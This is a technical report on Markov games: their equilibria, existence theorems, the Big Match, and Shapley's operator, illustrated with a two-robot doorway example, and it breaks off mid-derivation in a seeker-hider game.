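# Markov games: equilibria, learning dynamics and their use to prescribe behaviour in control, robotics and economics

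## What a Markov game is and what it means to prescribe behaviour with one

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents who act at the same time in a shared environment. At each step, every agent picks an action, and the current state and joint action determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Researchers have applied the model to pricing, advertising, fisheries and game-playing programs. Engineers also use it to decide how a group of machines should behave.

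The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953) and proved that two players with opposed interests always have an equilibrium in simple policies. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) brought it into reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Many later papers wrongly credit Littman with the model. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a blog post from a group working in the field, corrects this error.

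### The model and a small example

A Markov game consists of:

- agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states S;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, so that a joint action is a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agents take joint action a in state s;
- a reward function rᵢ(s, a) for each agent;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

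The word "Markov" refers to the transition probabilities, which depend on the current state and joint action and on nothing earlier.

Two robots are waiting at a narrow door. At each step, each robot chooses Go or Yield. If exactly one goes, it earns 1 immediately, and the other follows one step later and earns 1 then. If both go, they collide, each loses 1, and both wait again. If both yield, they wait. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received one step later is worth 0.9 now.

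| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | −1 each, then both wait again | 1 for robot 1, 0.9 for robot 2 |
| Robot 1 yields | 0.9 for robot 1, 1 for robot 2 | 0 each, then both wait again |

Strictly, this doorway game has four states: both robots waiting, only robot 1 waiting, only robot 2 waiting, and both through. The robots' choices affect what happens only when both are waiting. A robot waiting alone passes at the next step whatever it picks, and after that all rewards are zero.

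Littman reads the discount factor as the probability that the game continues after the current move. On this reading, the robots' errand has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step. Without discounting, some Markov games have no optimal policy, because an agent may do best by putting off a risky action for ever.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, for instance "while both of us wait, go with probability one half". A Markov policy can also depend on the time step, as in "go on even steps, yield on odd ones". A history-dependent policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, as in "go until the first collision, then always yield". As Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) point out in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, history-dependent policies form an infinite-dimensional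 space, so the standard existence theorem for one-shot games does not carry over directly. Much of the theory uses stationary policies instead, and an equilibrium in stationary policies exists when the numbers of states, actions and agents are finite.

The value of a state to agent i is the expected discounted sum of its rewards from that state onward, given everyone's policies:

Vᵢ(s) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

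For stationary policies there is a recursive form that is easier to work with. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agents' policies together produce joint action a in state s. Then

Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) ]

So the value today is the average immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the agents land.

If both robots flip a fair coin at every step, each of the four outcomes in the table has probability 1/4. Let v be the value of waiting, which is the same for both robots by symmetry. A collision is worth −1 + 0.9v, going alone is worth 1, following is worth 0.9, and a mutual yield is worth 0.9v. Averaging the four gives v = 0.225 + 0.45v, so v = 0.225/0.55, or about 0.41. This is a poor result, since a robot that is sure of going second gets 0.9.

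Several familiar models are special cases of Markov games. With one agent, a Markov game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning. With one state, it is a repeated game, in which the agents face the same payoff table every round. If two agents' rewards always sum to zero, the game is zero-sum, and if all agents receive the same reward, it is a team game. The doorway game is general-sum and fits none of these special cases. Both robots do better if they avoid a collision, but each does slightly better if it goes first.

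In a team game, where all agents have the same reward, a central planner who picks the joint action faces an ordinary MDP. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that this equivalence fails when agents choose separately, because it preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which joint action each agent will follow when several are optimal. In the doorway example, if each robot earned the sum of both rewards, either order of passage would be worth 1.9 to both, and a planner could pick one at random. Two robots deciding separately could both choose to go first, and they would then collide.

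### Best responses, and what happens when everyone learns

*Common Inaccuracies* argues that a common statement of the goal in a Markov game, "each agent maximises its expected reward", does not yet define a problem, because an agent's expected reward depends on what the others do. Littman similarly observes that in many Markov games no policy is best against every opponent.

Once the other agents' policies are fixed, the problem is well defined. Suppose they are stationary, and write a₋ᵢ for the other agents' actions and π₋ᵢ for the policies that generate them. Agent i can average the others out of the model:

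ρᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where both sums run over the others' possible actions. What remains has one agent, one reward function ρᵢ and one set of transition probabilities Tᵢ. It is an MDP, and its optimal policy is agent i's best response. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and involves no randomness, so the same holds for best responses to fixed stationary policies.

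If robot 2 keeps flipping its coin and robot 1 goes, robot 1 earns 1 half the time and −1 + 0.9v the other half, an average of 0.45v. If robot 1 yields instead, it earns 0.9 half the time and 0.9v the other half, an average of 0.45 + 0.45v. Yielding is better by 0.45 whatever v is. If robot 1 always yields, it gets v = 0.45/0.55, about 0.82, which is twice what it got by flipping a coin.

If both robots learn this at once, both switch to yielding, because it is the best response to a partner that flips a coin. They then wait for ever and earn nothing. Against a partner that always yields, Go is worth 1, so both switch to Go. They then collide at every step, which is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Against a partner that always goes, yielding is worth 0.9, so both go back to yielding. Each robot solves its MDP correctly, but that MDP treats the partner's policy as fixed, and the partner has changed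 its policy by the time the robot acts.

The cycle depends on the robots switching at the same time. If robot 1 changes first and robot 2 responds, robot 1 yields, robot 2 goes, and neither has a reason to change again. In general, outcomes vary widely with the game and the learning rule. Shamma (2019), in *Game theory, learning, and control systems*, lists convergence to an equilibrium, a systematic preference for some equilibria over others, failure to converge, and chaos. This matters because the simplest way to train several agents is to give each one a single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that the usual justification for this approach holds only if the other agents are fixed, but during training they all change.

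An agent's behaviour also shapes what the others learn. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) show this with a small repeated game in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* The row player chooses Up or Down and the column player Left or Right, with payoffs (row first) of 1, 0 for Up-Left, 3, 2 for Up-Right, 2, 1 for Down-Left and 4, 0 for Down-Right. Down gives the row player a higher payoff whatever the column player does. But a column player who adapts will answer a steady Down with Left, which gives the row player 2, and a steady Up with Right, which gives 3. The row player therefore does better by playing Up consistently, which teaches the column player to play Right.

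The same can happen at the door. If a robot insists on going first and collides once before its partner learns to yield, it gets −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 for that passage instead of 0.9. It then gains an extra 0.1 at every later meeting, so it recovers the loss of 1 after ten of them, ignoring discounting between meetings.

### Describing, computing and prescribing

Shoham and colleagues complained more broadly that researchers on multi-agent learning rarely made clear what they wanted a learning rule for. They distinguished five agendas.

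In the computational agenda, learning is a way to calculate something about the game, usually an equilibrium. Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the observed frequencies of the other's past actions, began in 1951 as a method of this kind. The descriptive agenda studies how people, animals or organisations actually learn, and is tested against data, typically from laboratory experiments. The normative agenda, as Shoham and colleagues call it, studies which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. They found very few examples of such work. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine see little point in it. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* (2007), they reply that economists want to know whether play will come to look like an equilibrium, and that assuming the learning rules start in one begs the question.

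The remaining two agendas are prescriptive and ask how agents *should* learn. In the cooperative agenda, a designer wants to control a system through many local controllers, and judges the result by what the group achieves and how much computation, communication and time it needs. In the non-cooperative agenda, the designer wants to build one agent that earns a high reward when interacting with other agents of a specified kind.

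An equilibrium can be weak advice for that single agent. Shoham and colleagues cite a 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto with 495 entrants. The winner tried to predict opponents' moves rather than randomising evenly, which is the equilibrium strategy. Fudenberg and Levine answer that the winner of a tournament need not have played an equilibrium strategy, and that the relevant question is whether the population as a whole resembles one. This seems right about prediction, but it doesn't make the equilibrium better advice, because a player who randomises evenly only breaks even on average against any opponent and so can't exploit a predictable one.

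Fudenberg and Levine say that economists put description and prediction first and have given little attention to the cooperative prescriptive agenda. Control engineers have taken it up. In *Game Theory and Distributed Control*, Marden and Shamma (2015) contrast the traditional use of game theory, to model and influence behaviour in societies, with its newer use to prescribe behaviour in engineered systems. In the lecture slides *Game Theoretic Learning for Networked Control Systems*, Shamma (2009) describes the difference in terms of a game's players, their choices and their preferences. All three are given in advance to someone who studies traffic, auctions or voting, but someone who programs a team of autonomous vehicles or a network of mobile sensors designs them.

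The designer can sometimes choose even the number of players. *Common Inaccuracies* gives the example of a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with k possible settings. A single controller would have to choose among k¹⁰⁰⁰ actions. If a hundred agents controlled ten variables each, each agent would choose among only k¹⁰. There would still be k¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions, and the agents would have to coordinate.

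Many real systems fall in between, with the engineer designing some of the players and taking the rest as given. One example, from Shamma's 2019 article, is a road shared by human drivers and autonomous cars.

An engineer may not need an equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues think equilibrium analysis rarely has a role in the cooperative agenda, because the agents "have no freedom to deviate from the prescribed algorithm". If the engineer can compute a good joint policy and install it, I see no answer to this objection within the model, and analysing the problem as a game is unnecessary.

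The case for prescribing an equilibrium is that, in a large network, no component may know enough to compute the joint policy, and each can only adjust its own behaviour in response to its own reward. This process can settle only where no component can gain by changing its behaviour alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control* (Gopalakrishnan, 2010) therefore treats an equilibrium as a stable operating point of a system whose components are programmed to act in their "self-interest".

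### What the designer chooses

An engineer who prescribes behaviour with a Markov game has four main choices to make.

One choice the designer makes is the state, meaning what the agents can condition their actions on. If a light above the door shows 1 or 2 at random, the two robots can follow the rule "go if the light shows your number". They then never collide, and each goes first half the time. Two independent stationary policies cannot achieve this without the light. Much of the work on game-theoretic control uses games with a single state, so its usual lists of what a designer must specify omit this choice.

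The designer can also choose the rewards, which need not represent any actual preferences of the machines. *Distributed control and game design* (2019), a thesis, says that the equilibria these rewards create should coincide with the best outcomes for the whole system, or come provably close to them. It also notes that choosing the rewards has had much less attention than the learning algorithms.

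The designer must also either choose a target equilibrium or let the learning process determine it. The doorway game has more than one equilibrium, and "robot 1 first" and "robot 2 first" are equally good for the pair.

The learning rule determines whether the agents reach the intended behaviour. Shamma's 2009 slides sort these rules by what an agent must observe: the actions of every other agent, an aggregate report such as a traffic bulletin, or only its own payoff. The slides also list what to measure, including communication and processing per step, speed of convergence and the group's final performance.

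These choices interact, because a learning rule that works well with one set of rewards can fail with another. Gopalakrishnan observes that most applications have therefore tailored the rule and the rewards to each other case by case. He proposes fixing a class of games in advance. The reward designer then guarantees that the game belongs to the class, and the designer of the learning rule guarantees that it works on every game in the class. He compares this to the Internet Protocol, which lets applications ignore the details of the network beneath them.

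## The equilibria a Markov game can have

In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Game theorists use several versions of this idea, which differ in what the agents can coordinate on while the system runs, such as a clock or a shared random signal, and in the states from which the condition has to hold. The doorway game has several kinds of equilibria and is small enough to solve by hand.

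### Solving the doorway game

In the doorway game, each robot loses 1 if they collide. A robot's best response is to yield and earn 0.9 if its partner always goes, and to go and earn 1 if its partner always yields. "Robot 1 first" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which robot 1 earns 1 and robot 2 earns 0.9. "Robot 2 first" is another, with the values swapped.

There is also an equilibrium in which both robots randomise. A robot will randomise only if Go and Yield are worth the same to it. Let p be the probability that its partner goes, and v the value of waiting at the door. Then

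v = p(−1 + 0.9v) + (1 − p)  (the value of Go)

v = 0.9p + (1 − p)0.9v  (the value of Yield)

Eliminating v leaves 0.99p² + 0.2p − 0.1 = 0, so p is about 0.232 and v about 0.677. At each step there is a 59% chance that both robots yield, a 5% chance that they collide and a 36% chance that exactly one goes. The game has no other equilibrium in stationary policies. If one robot is certain to go or yield, the other has only one best response, and if both randomise, the two equations determine p.

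The symmetric equilibrium is practical because an engineer can install the same program in both robots without telling either one its number, but it wastes a lot of time. If the robots instead follow the random light above the door, each gets an average of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Neither can gain by disobeying the light. When it signals a robot to go, the robot gets 1 by going and only 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 by yielding. When it signals a robot to yield, the robot gets 0.9 by yielding and −1 + 0.855 = −0.145 by going. Following the light is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and it gives each robot 0.27 more than the symmetric equilibrium does.

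This difference comes almost entirely from the robots' inability to coordinate their random choices, rather than from selfishness. Even a planner who had to install the same independent stationary policy in both robots could achieve at most about 0.680, with each robot going about 20% of the time.

When a game has several equilibria, a designer who prescribes "an equilibrium" also has to say which one. Suppose each robot computes the equilibria on board and picks "robot 1 first" or "robot 2 first" at random. Half the time they pick the same one and pass smoothly. A quarter of the time each expects to go first, and they collide at every step, which is worth −10. In the remaining quarter both yield for ever and earn nothing. The average is (1 + 0.9 − 10 + 0)/4, or about −2, because half the time the robots play their parts in different equilibria.

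### The definitions

Vᵢ(s; π) denotes agent i's value at state s when the agents follow the joint policy π, and Vᵢ(μ; π) denotes its average over a distribution μ of starting states. A joint policy is a *product policy* if the agents choose independently, so that π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s).

A **Nash equilibrium** is a product policy π for which

Vᵢ(μ; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(μ; π)  for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

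A **Markov perfect equilibrium** satisfies the same inequality from every state s:

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(s; π)  for every i, every πᵢ′ and every s.

If π is stationary, it is enough to check stationary alternatives, because no history-dependent policy does better against stationary opponents.

The word "perfect" matters when an error takes the robots to a state their policies would otherwise avoid. Suppose robot 1 starts one step back from the door and can take another route worth 0.85. Both robots' policies are to go whenever both are waiting at the door. Robot 1 takes the other route, because driving to the door and yielding there would be worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Robot 2 then has the door to itself and never has to act on its policy for meeting a rival. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, because neither robot can gain by changing its own policy from the starting state. But if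 a navigation error brings robot 1 to the door anyway, the two collide at every step. A Markov perfect equilibrium rules these policies out because it requires that neither robot could gain by changing its policy from any state, including the one where both are at the door.

If μ gives every state a positive probability, the two conditions are equivalent, because a best response to stationary policies maximises the value at all states at once. They differ for approximate equilibria. In an **ε-equilibrium**, each agent can gain at most ε by deviating, so the right-hand side of the inequality becomes Vᵢ + ε. If the average gain over μ is at most ε, the gain at state s can still be as large as ε/μ(s), which is large when the game rarely starts in s.

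An approximate equilibrium need not be close to an exact one, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) illustrate with a small matrix game in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For example, suppose one agent chooses Top or Bottom and the other Left or Right, with payoffs of 10, 10 for Top-Left, 0, 0 for Top-Right, 1, 1.01 for Bottom-Left and 1, 1 for Bottom-Right. The only equilibrium is Top-Left. Bottom-Right is an approximate equilibrium because neither agent can gain more than 0.01 by changing its action alone, but each earns 1 there instead of 10.

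If the agents share random signals, π need not be a product policy. A **coarse correlated equilibrium** (CCE) is any joint policy that satisfies the Nash inequality, where π₋ᵢ now means the others' part of the plan with agent i's recommendations ignored. The agent must decide whether to abandon the plan before it sees what the plan tells it to do. In a **correlated equilibrium** it may decide afterwards. Let φᵢ be any rule that turns the current state and agent i's recommended action into an action, and let φᵢ∘π be the plan π with agent i applying that rule. Then

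Vᵢ(s; φᵢ∘π) ≤ Vᵢ(s; π)  for every i, every φᵢ and every s,

or the same with μ in place of s for the weaker version. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE.

With only Go and Yield at the door, correlated equilibria and CCEs coincide, because always going amounts to disobeying every recommendation to yield. They differ if each robot has a third action, Flash, which is yielding with the headlights flashing and lowers its payoff by 0.05. Suppose the light now signals one robot to go and the other to flash. Each robot gets (1 + 0.85)/2 = 0.925 on average. A robot that ignored the light would face a partner that goes half the time and could get at most 0.82, so the plan is a CCE. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a robot instructed to flash does better by yielding without flashing. A CCE can thus include actions that no agent would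 ever choose for itself, and a learning rule that guarantees only a CCE doesn't rule them out.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) defines stationary, nonstationary and perfect versions of both Nash equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium. The stationary versions are hard to compute. The paper multiplies all values by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.01 in the paper corresponds to 0.1 in this report.

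A nonstationary policy can depend on the step number, so writing one down in full would take infinite space. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore specify the policy only for about the first log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps and let the agents do anything afterwards. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 46 steps, after which less than 1% of the total discount weight remains.

### What the agents need while they run

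| Kind of equilibrium | In the doorway game | Value to robots 1 and 2 | What the robots need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary Nash, fixed order | Robot 1 goes, robot 2 yields | 1 and 0.9 | Agreed roles |
| Stationary Nash, symmetric | Each goes with probability 0.232 | 0.677 each | Private random numbers |
| Nonstationary Nash | Robot 1 goes on odd steps, robot 2 on even steps | 1 and 0.9 on an odd step, swapped on an even one | Synchronised clocks |
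| Correlated | The light picks who goes | 0.95 each | A random signal that both can see |

The robots can take turns by the clock instead of using the light. This also gives each of them 0.95 on average if they are as likely to meet on an odd step as on an even one. However, if one robot's clock is a step ahead, they alternate between colliding and both yielding, which is worth about −5.

Correlated plans in longer games can need more than one public coin flip. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, distinguishes three kinds of equilibrium by their signals. A sunspot equilibrium uses a public random signal, a correlated equilibrium lets each player have a private signal drawn once before play, and an extensive-form correlated equilibrium sends new private signals at every step, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. Neyman's sunspot signal arrives once,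 before play, whereas Munk and Solan let the players observe a new one at every stage. The correlated equilibria defined above use a new recommendation at each step, so they are closer to Neyman's extensive-form kind than to what Neyman calls correlated equilibria.

A public signal is enough in the doorway example. Private signals help when a good plan depends on an agent not knowing what the others have been told, but they require a trusted device that can contact each agent separately at every step.

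### Existence when agents discount the future

Shapley's 1953 theorem covered two players with opposed interests. In 1964 two papers extended it to any number of agents with any rewards. One of them, *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964), proved that a game with finitely many agents, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies, even if each agent has its own discount factor. These policies form an equilibrium from every starting state, so the equilibrium is Markov perfect.

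Fink works with costs, but the proof is the same for rewards:

1. Fix a joint policy π and a guess v of the agents' future values. For each agent and state, find the most the agent can get from its immediate reward plus γ times the guessed value of the next state, while the others follow π. This gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d, the new ones differ by at most γd. Repeating the step therefore leads to a single set of values, which are the values of the agents' best responses to π.
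2. Let Φ(π) be the set of all joint policies in which every agent, at every state, chooses action probabilities that attain this maximum. An agent's payoff in one step is linear in its own probabilities, so a mixture of two maximisers is again a maximiser. The set Φ(π) is therefore convex.
3. The best-response values change continuously with π. It follows that if a sequence of policies converges, and best responses to them converge too, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the policies.
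4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that a map with these properties has a policy π that belongs to its own set Φ(π). In that policy every agent is already playing a best response, so it is an equilibrium.

In the doorway game, if π has each robot go with probability 0.5, Φ(π) contains only "both yield", so π is not an equilibrium. If each robot instead goes with probability 0.232, every choice is a best response. Φ(π) then contains all pairs of probabilities, including π, so π is an equilibrium.

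Fink notes that the argument still works if the policies are restricted to a closed convex set. For example, if an engineer required each robot to yield at least a tenth of the time at every state, an equilibrium among the permitted policies would still exist.

The companion paper by Takahashi (1964), *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, allows actions from a continuous range, such as a steering angle, provided that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. It replaces discounting with a chance of stopping at every step that never falls below a fixed positive number, which has the same effect. Both theorems assume finitely many states, although Fink adds that the results extend to countably many.

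Less is known about games with continuous states, which robots often have because their positions and speeds are continuous. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) shows that, under its conditions on a general state space, stationary ε-equilibria exist for every ε > 0. Exact stationary equilibria are known to exist only in special classes of such games. An approximate equilibrium is probably enough for engineering, since the model itself is never exact.

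### Long-run averages and the Big Match

In some applications there is no good reason to discount rewards. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) gives financial markets and energy trading between households as examples where the long-run average reward is a more natural measure. Fink's proof does not work for average rewards, because the factor γ in step 1 becomes 1 and successive guesses no longer have to get closer together. In fact, some games with average rewards have no stationary equilibrium.

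The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. At every step, player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1, and player 1 chooses to continue or stop. If player 1 continues, it earns the number that player 2 picked. If player 1 stops, its payoff at every step from then on is fixed at 1 if player 2 had just picked 0, and at 0 if player 2 had just picked 1. Player 2 wants player 1 to earn as little as possible.

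Player 2 can hold player 1's average payoff to 1/2 by flipping a fair coin at every step. Player 1 cannot guarantee an average above 0 with a Markov policy, even one that uses the step number. If player 2 knows the probability with which player 1 stops at each step, it can pick 1 until the chance of player 1 stopping later is close to zero, and pick 0 from then on. If player 1 has stopped by then, it almost certainly did so on a 1 and earns nothing afterwards. If it hasn't, it will probably continue for ever and earn 0 each time.

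Discounting hides this problem. For every γ below 1, the game's value is 1/2, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Player 1 can guarantee this value by stopping with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at each step, which is 1/11 for γ = 0.9. This probability goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so in the limit player 1 never stops, and player 2 can respond by always picking 0.

If player 1 remembers what player 2 has done, it can do almost as well as in the discounted game. Blackwell and Ferguson showed this in 1968, and *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a short proof. Let m be the number of 1s that player 2 has picked so far minus the number of 0s, and choose a whole number M. At each turn, player 1 stops with probability 1/(m + M + 1)². Player 1 rarely risks stopping when player 2 has mostly picked 1s, and it has earned well by then. If player 2 has mostly picked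 0s, player 1 has earned little, but player 2 is likely to pick a 0 on the turn when player 1 stops.

The square in the formula keeps player 1's expected position exactly the same whatever player 2 picks. Let g(M) = M/(2(M + 1)) be the amount player 1 secures, and let q = 1/(M + 1)² be the probability of stopping when m = 0. If player 2 picks 0, player 1 either wins outright or continues as if M were one smaller, and q + (1 − q)g(M − 1) = g(M). If player 2 picks 1, player 1 either loses outright or continues as if M were one larger, and (1 − q)g(M + 1) = g(M). Over T steps this secures an average of at least g(M) − M/(2T), which is 0.49 when M = 99 and T = 9,900. A larger M brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2, but player 1 needs more steps to get near it.

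Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that in every finite two-player zero-sum Markov game, for any ε > 0, each player has one policy that is within ε of optimal in all sufficiently long games and for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. In Renault's description of the construction, the player keeps an artificial discount factor and at each step plays the stationary policy that is optimal for it. The player raises the factor after good rewards, becoming more patient, and lowers it after bad ones. Such policies can need little memory. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) reports earlier work on the Big Match in which the number of memory states needed up to step n grows only as a power of log n, and reduces the memory requirement for stochastic games in general.

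With general rewards, the corresponding goal is a uniform equilibrium, which means that for every ε, a single set of policies is an ε-equilibrium in all sufficiently long games and gives nearly the same payoffs in each. Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has one. Whether this holds for three or more players is an open question. Neyman's November 2026 paper still lists it as unsolved, and *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) calls it one of the main open problems in game theory.

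Researchers have solved some special cases, starting with Solan's 1999 result for three-player absorbing games. In an absorbing game, such as the Big Match, only one state can ever be left. The 2025 paper adds a class of absorbing games with any number of players, who earn nothing until play leaves that state and positive payoffs afterwards. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) solves the three-player case of a related problem, in which players choose only when to stop. For more than three players, its result requires each step to bring new information fine enough to serve as a random signal.

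Part of the difficulty is that threats work differently with more than two players. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most that a player can secure equals the least that its opponent can hold it to, and Vieille's proof uses such games. The two amounts generally differ when there are more players, as *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (2022) points out. The opponents may have to coordinate their random choices to hold a player to what it can secure, and they can't do that with independent policies.

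Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite game, with any number of players, has a uniform extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator sends the players private signals at every step. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022) shows that approximate equilibria of this kind also exist for much more general payoffs, but that exact ones may not. With such a mediator, a designer who cares about long-run averages can therefore count on a near-equilibrium even for three or more agents. Without one, the designer can still discount future payoffs and rely on Fink's theorem, but the resulting policies may become useless as γ approaches 1, as in the Big Match.

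### When one agent commits first

In a **Stackelberg**, or leader-follower, equilibrium, one agent announces and commits to a policy, and the other responds. If b(π₁) is the follower's best response to π₁, the leader chooses π₁ to maximise V₁(μ; π₁, b(π₁)). At the door, a robot that can commit to going first gets 1, the same as in its preferred Nash equilibrium, and its commitment determines which equilibrium the pair will play.

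Commitment can also give the leader more than any Nash equilibrium. In Shoham and colleagues' game from the previous section, the only Nash equilibrium is Down-Left, which gives the row player 2. Committing to Up raises this to 3, and committing to a mixture can raise it further. The column player prefers Right as long as the row player plays Up with probability above 1/3, and at just over 1/3 the row player gets nearly 11/3, or about 3.67. The commitment must be binding, because Down always gives the row player more than this mixture does.

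A leader needs a credible way to commit, and the follower has to know the leader's policy before acting. Two robots that both believe they are the leader can collide. In a game with many states, the leader's best policy can also depend on where the game starts, because a commitment about one state affects what the follower does in others. Garrido-Merchán lists moving first, controlling what others observe and writing the payoff rules among the ways someone who controls part of an interaction can change its outcome.

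### Objectives that depend on how often things happen

Some goals don't fit the form of a reward for each step. A group of patrol robots should cover a building evenly, so the worth of another visit to a room depends on how often the robots already go there. Gemp and colleagues introduced **convex Markov games** in 2025 to model such goals. They use each agent's occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state:

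λᵢ(s, aᵢ) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and agent i takes aᵢ at step t)

When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i's value in an ordinary Markov game is a weighted sum of these shares. In a convex Markov game, the value can be any continuous concave function of them. Such a function can reward an agent for spreading its visits widely or for matching an expert's behaviour.

Fink's proof doesn't apply to these games because the values have no step-by-step recursion and the set of best responses need not be convex, since averaging two policies does not average the occupancy measures they produce. Gemp and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists by using a different fixed-point theorem, Debreu's, which doesn't require convexity.

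*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a simpler proof that equilibria exist, which also reveals more about them. If no small change to an agent's policy improves its objective to first order, then no change of any size improves it. An equilibrium is therefore a point at which a gradient step, projected back onto the set of valid policies, leaves every agent's policy unchanged. This projected step is a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a point exists. The proof starts from a distribution that gives every state a positive probability. Concentrating that distribution on a single state and taking a limit also yields a Markov perfect equilibrium.

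Their proof also covers games in which an agent's objective depends on the other agents' occupancy measures as well as its own, as it must when a team tries to match a target pattern of coverage together. The objective has to be jointly concave in all these measures. This excludes some simple objectives, such as the product of two agents' shares, and Barakat and colleagues leave open whether their theory extends to them.

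## Solving and learning two-player zero-sum games

A designer who wants agents to play an equilibrium first has to find one. This is easiest in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Pursuit and evasion is one example. Worst-case design can also be modelled this way. For example, robust control treats the disturbances acting on a machine as an opponent.

Zero-sum games also avoid a problem from the doorway game, where two robots that had picked different equilibria collided or waited forever. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives player 1 the same value. Any equilibrium policy of one player is also a best response to any equilibrium policy of the other, so each player can compute its policy alone.

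### Shapley's operator

In a zero-sum game with a single round, a matrix M lists what player 2 pays player 1 for each pair of actions. Player 1 chooses probabilities p for its actions to make its worst-case expected payment as large as possible. Player 2 chooses probabilities q to make its own worst case as small as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the two amounts are equal. This common amount is the value of the matrix, val(M), and a linear program computes it: choose p and a number z to maximise z, subject to

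Σ p(a₁) M(a₁, a₂) ≥ z  for every action a₂ of player 2.

In a Markov game, an action also affects the next state. Suppose the players already knew what each state was worth to player 1, and write v(s′) for that worth. Their choice in state s would then be an ordinary matrix game with entries

Mᵥ(a₁, a₂) = r(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) v(s′).

At every state s, Shapley's operator T replaces the guess v(s) with the value of this matrix, (Tv)(s) = val(Mᵥ). If the initial guess is zero everywhere, applying T n times gives the value of a game that stops after n rounds.

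The guesses converge because T, like the best-response step in Fink's proof, is a contraction, which means that it brings any two guesses closer together:

1. If every entry of a matrix rises by at most d, the expected payment under any p and q rises by at most d, so the value does too. The same holds for a fall. Hence |val(M) − val(M′)| is at most the largest difference between corresponding entries of M and M′.
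2. If two guesses v and w differ by at most d at every state, the entries of Mᵥ and M_w differ by at most γd, and by step 1 so do Tv and Tw.

Therefore, exactly one guess v* satisfies v* = Tv*, and after n rounds the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error.

This v* is the value of the Markov game. Suppose that in every state player 1 uses the optimal probabilities for the matrix built from v*. Whatever player 2 does, player 1's expected reward in this step plus γ times the expected v* of the next state is at least v*(s). Applying this inequality over n steps guarantees player 1 a discounted reward of at least v*(s), up to an error that vanishes like γⁿ. By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most v*(s) by using its own optimal probabilities in every state. The two stationary policies therefore form a Markov perfect equilibrium.

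### A seeker and a hider

In each round, a hider picks one of two places, L or R, and a seeker searches one of them. If the seeker finds the hider, the seeker wins 1 at L or 2 at R from the hider, and the game ends. If the seeker misses, neither player wins anything and they play another round, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The game has one active state, and v is its value to the seeker.

| | Hider at L | Hider at R |
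|---|---|---|
| Seeker searches L | 1 | 0.9v |
| Seeker searches R | 0.9v | 2 |

Write c = 0.9v for the worth of a miss. The seeker should search L with the probability p that makes the hider's two options equally good, so p + (1 − p)c = pc + 2(1 − p). This gives

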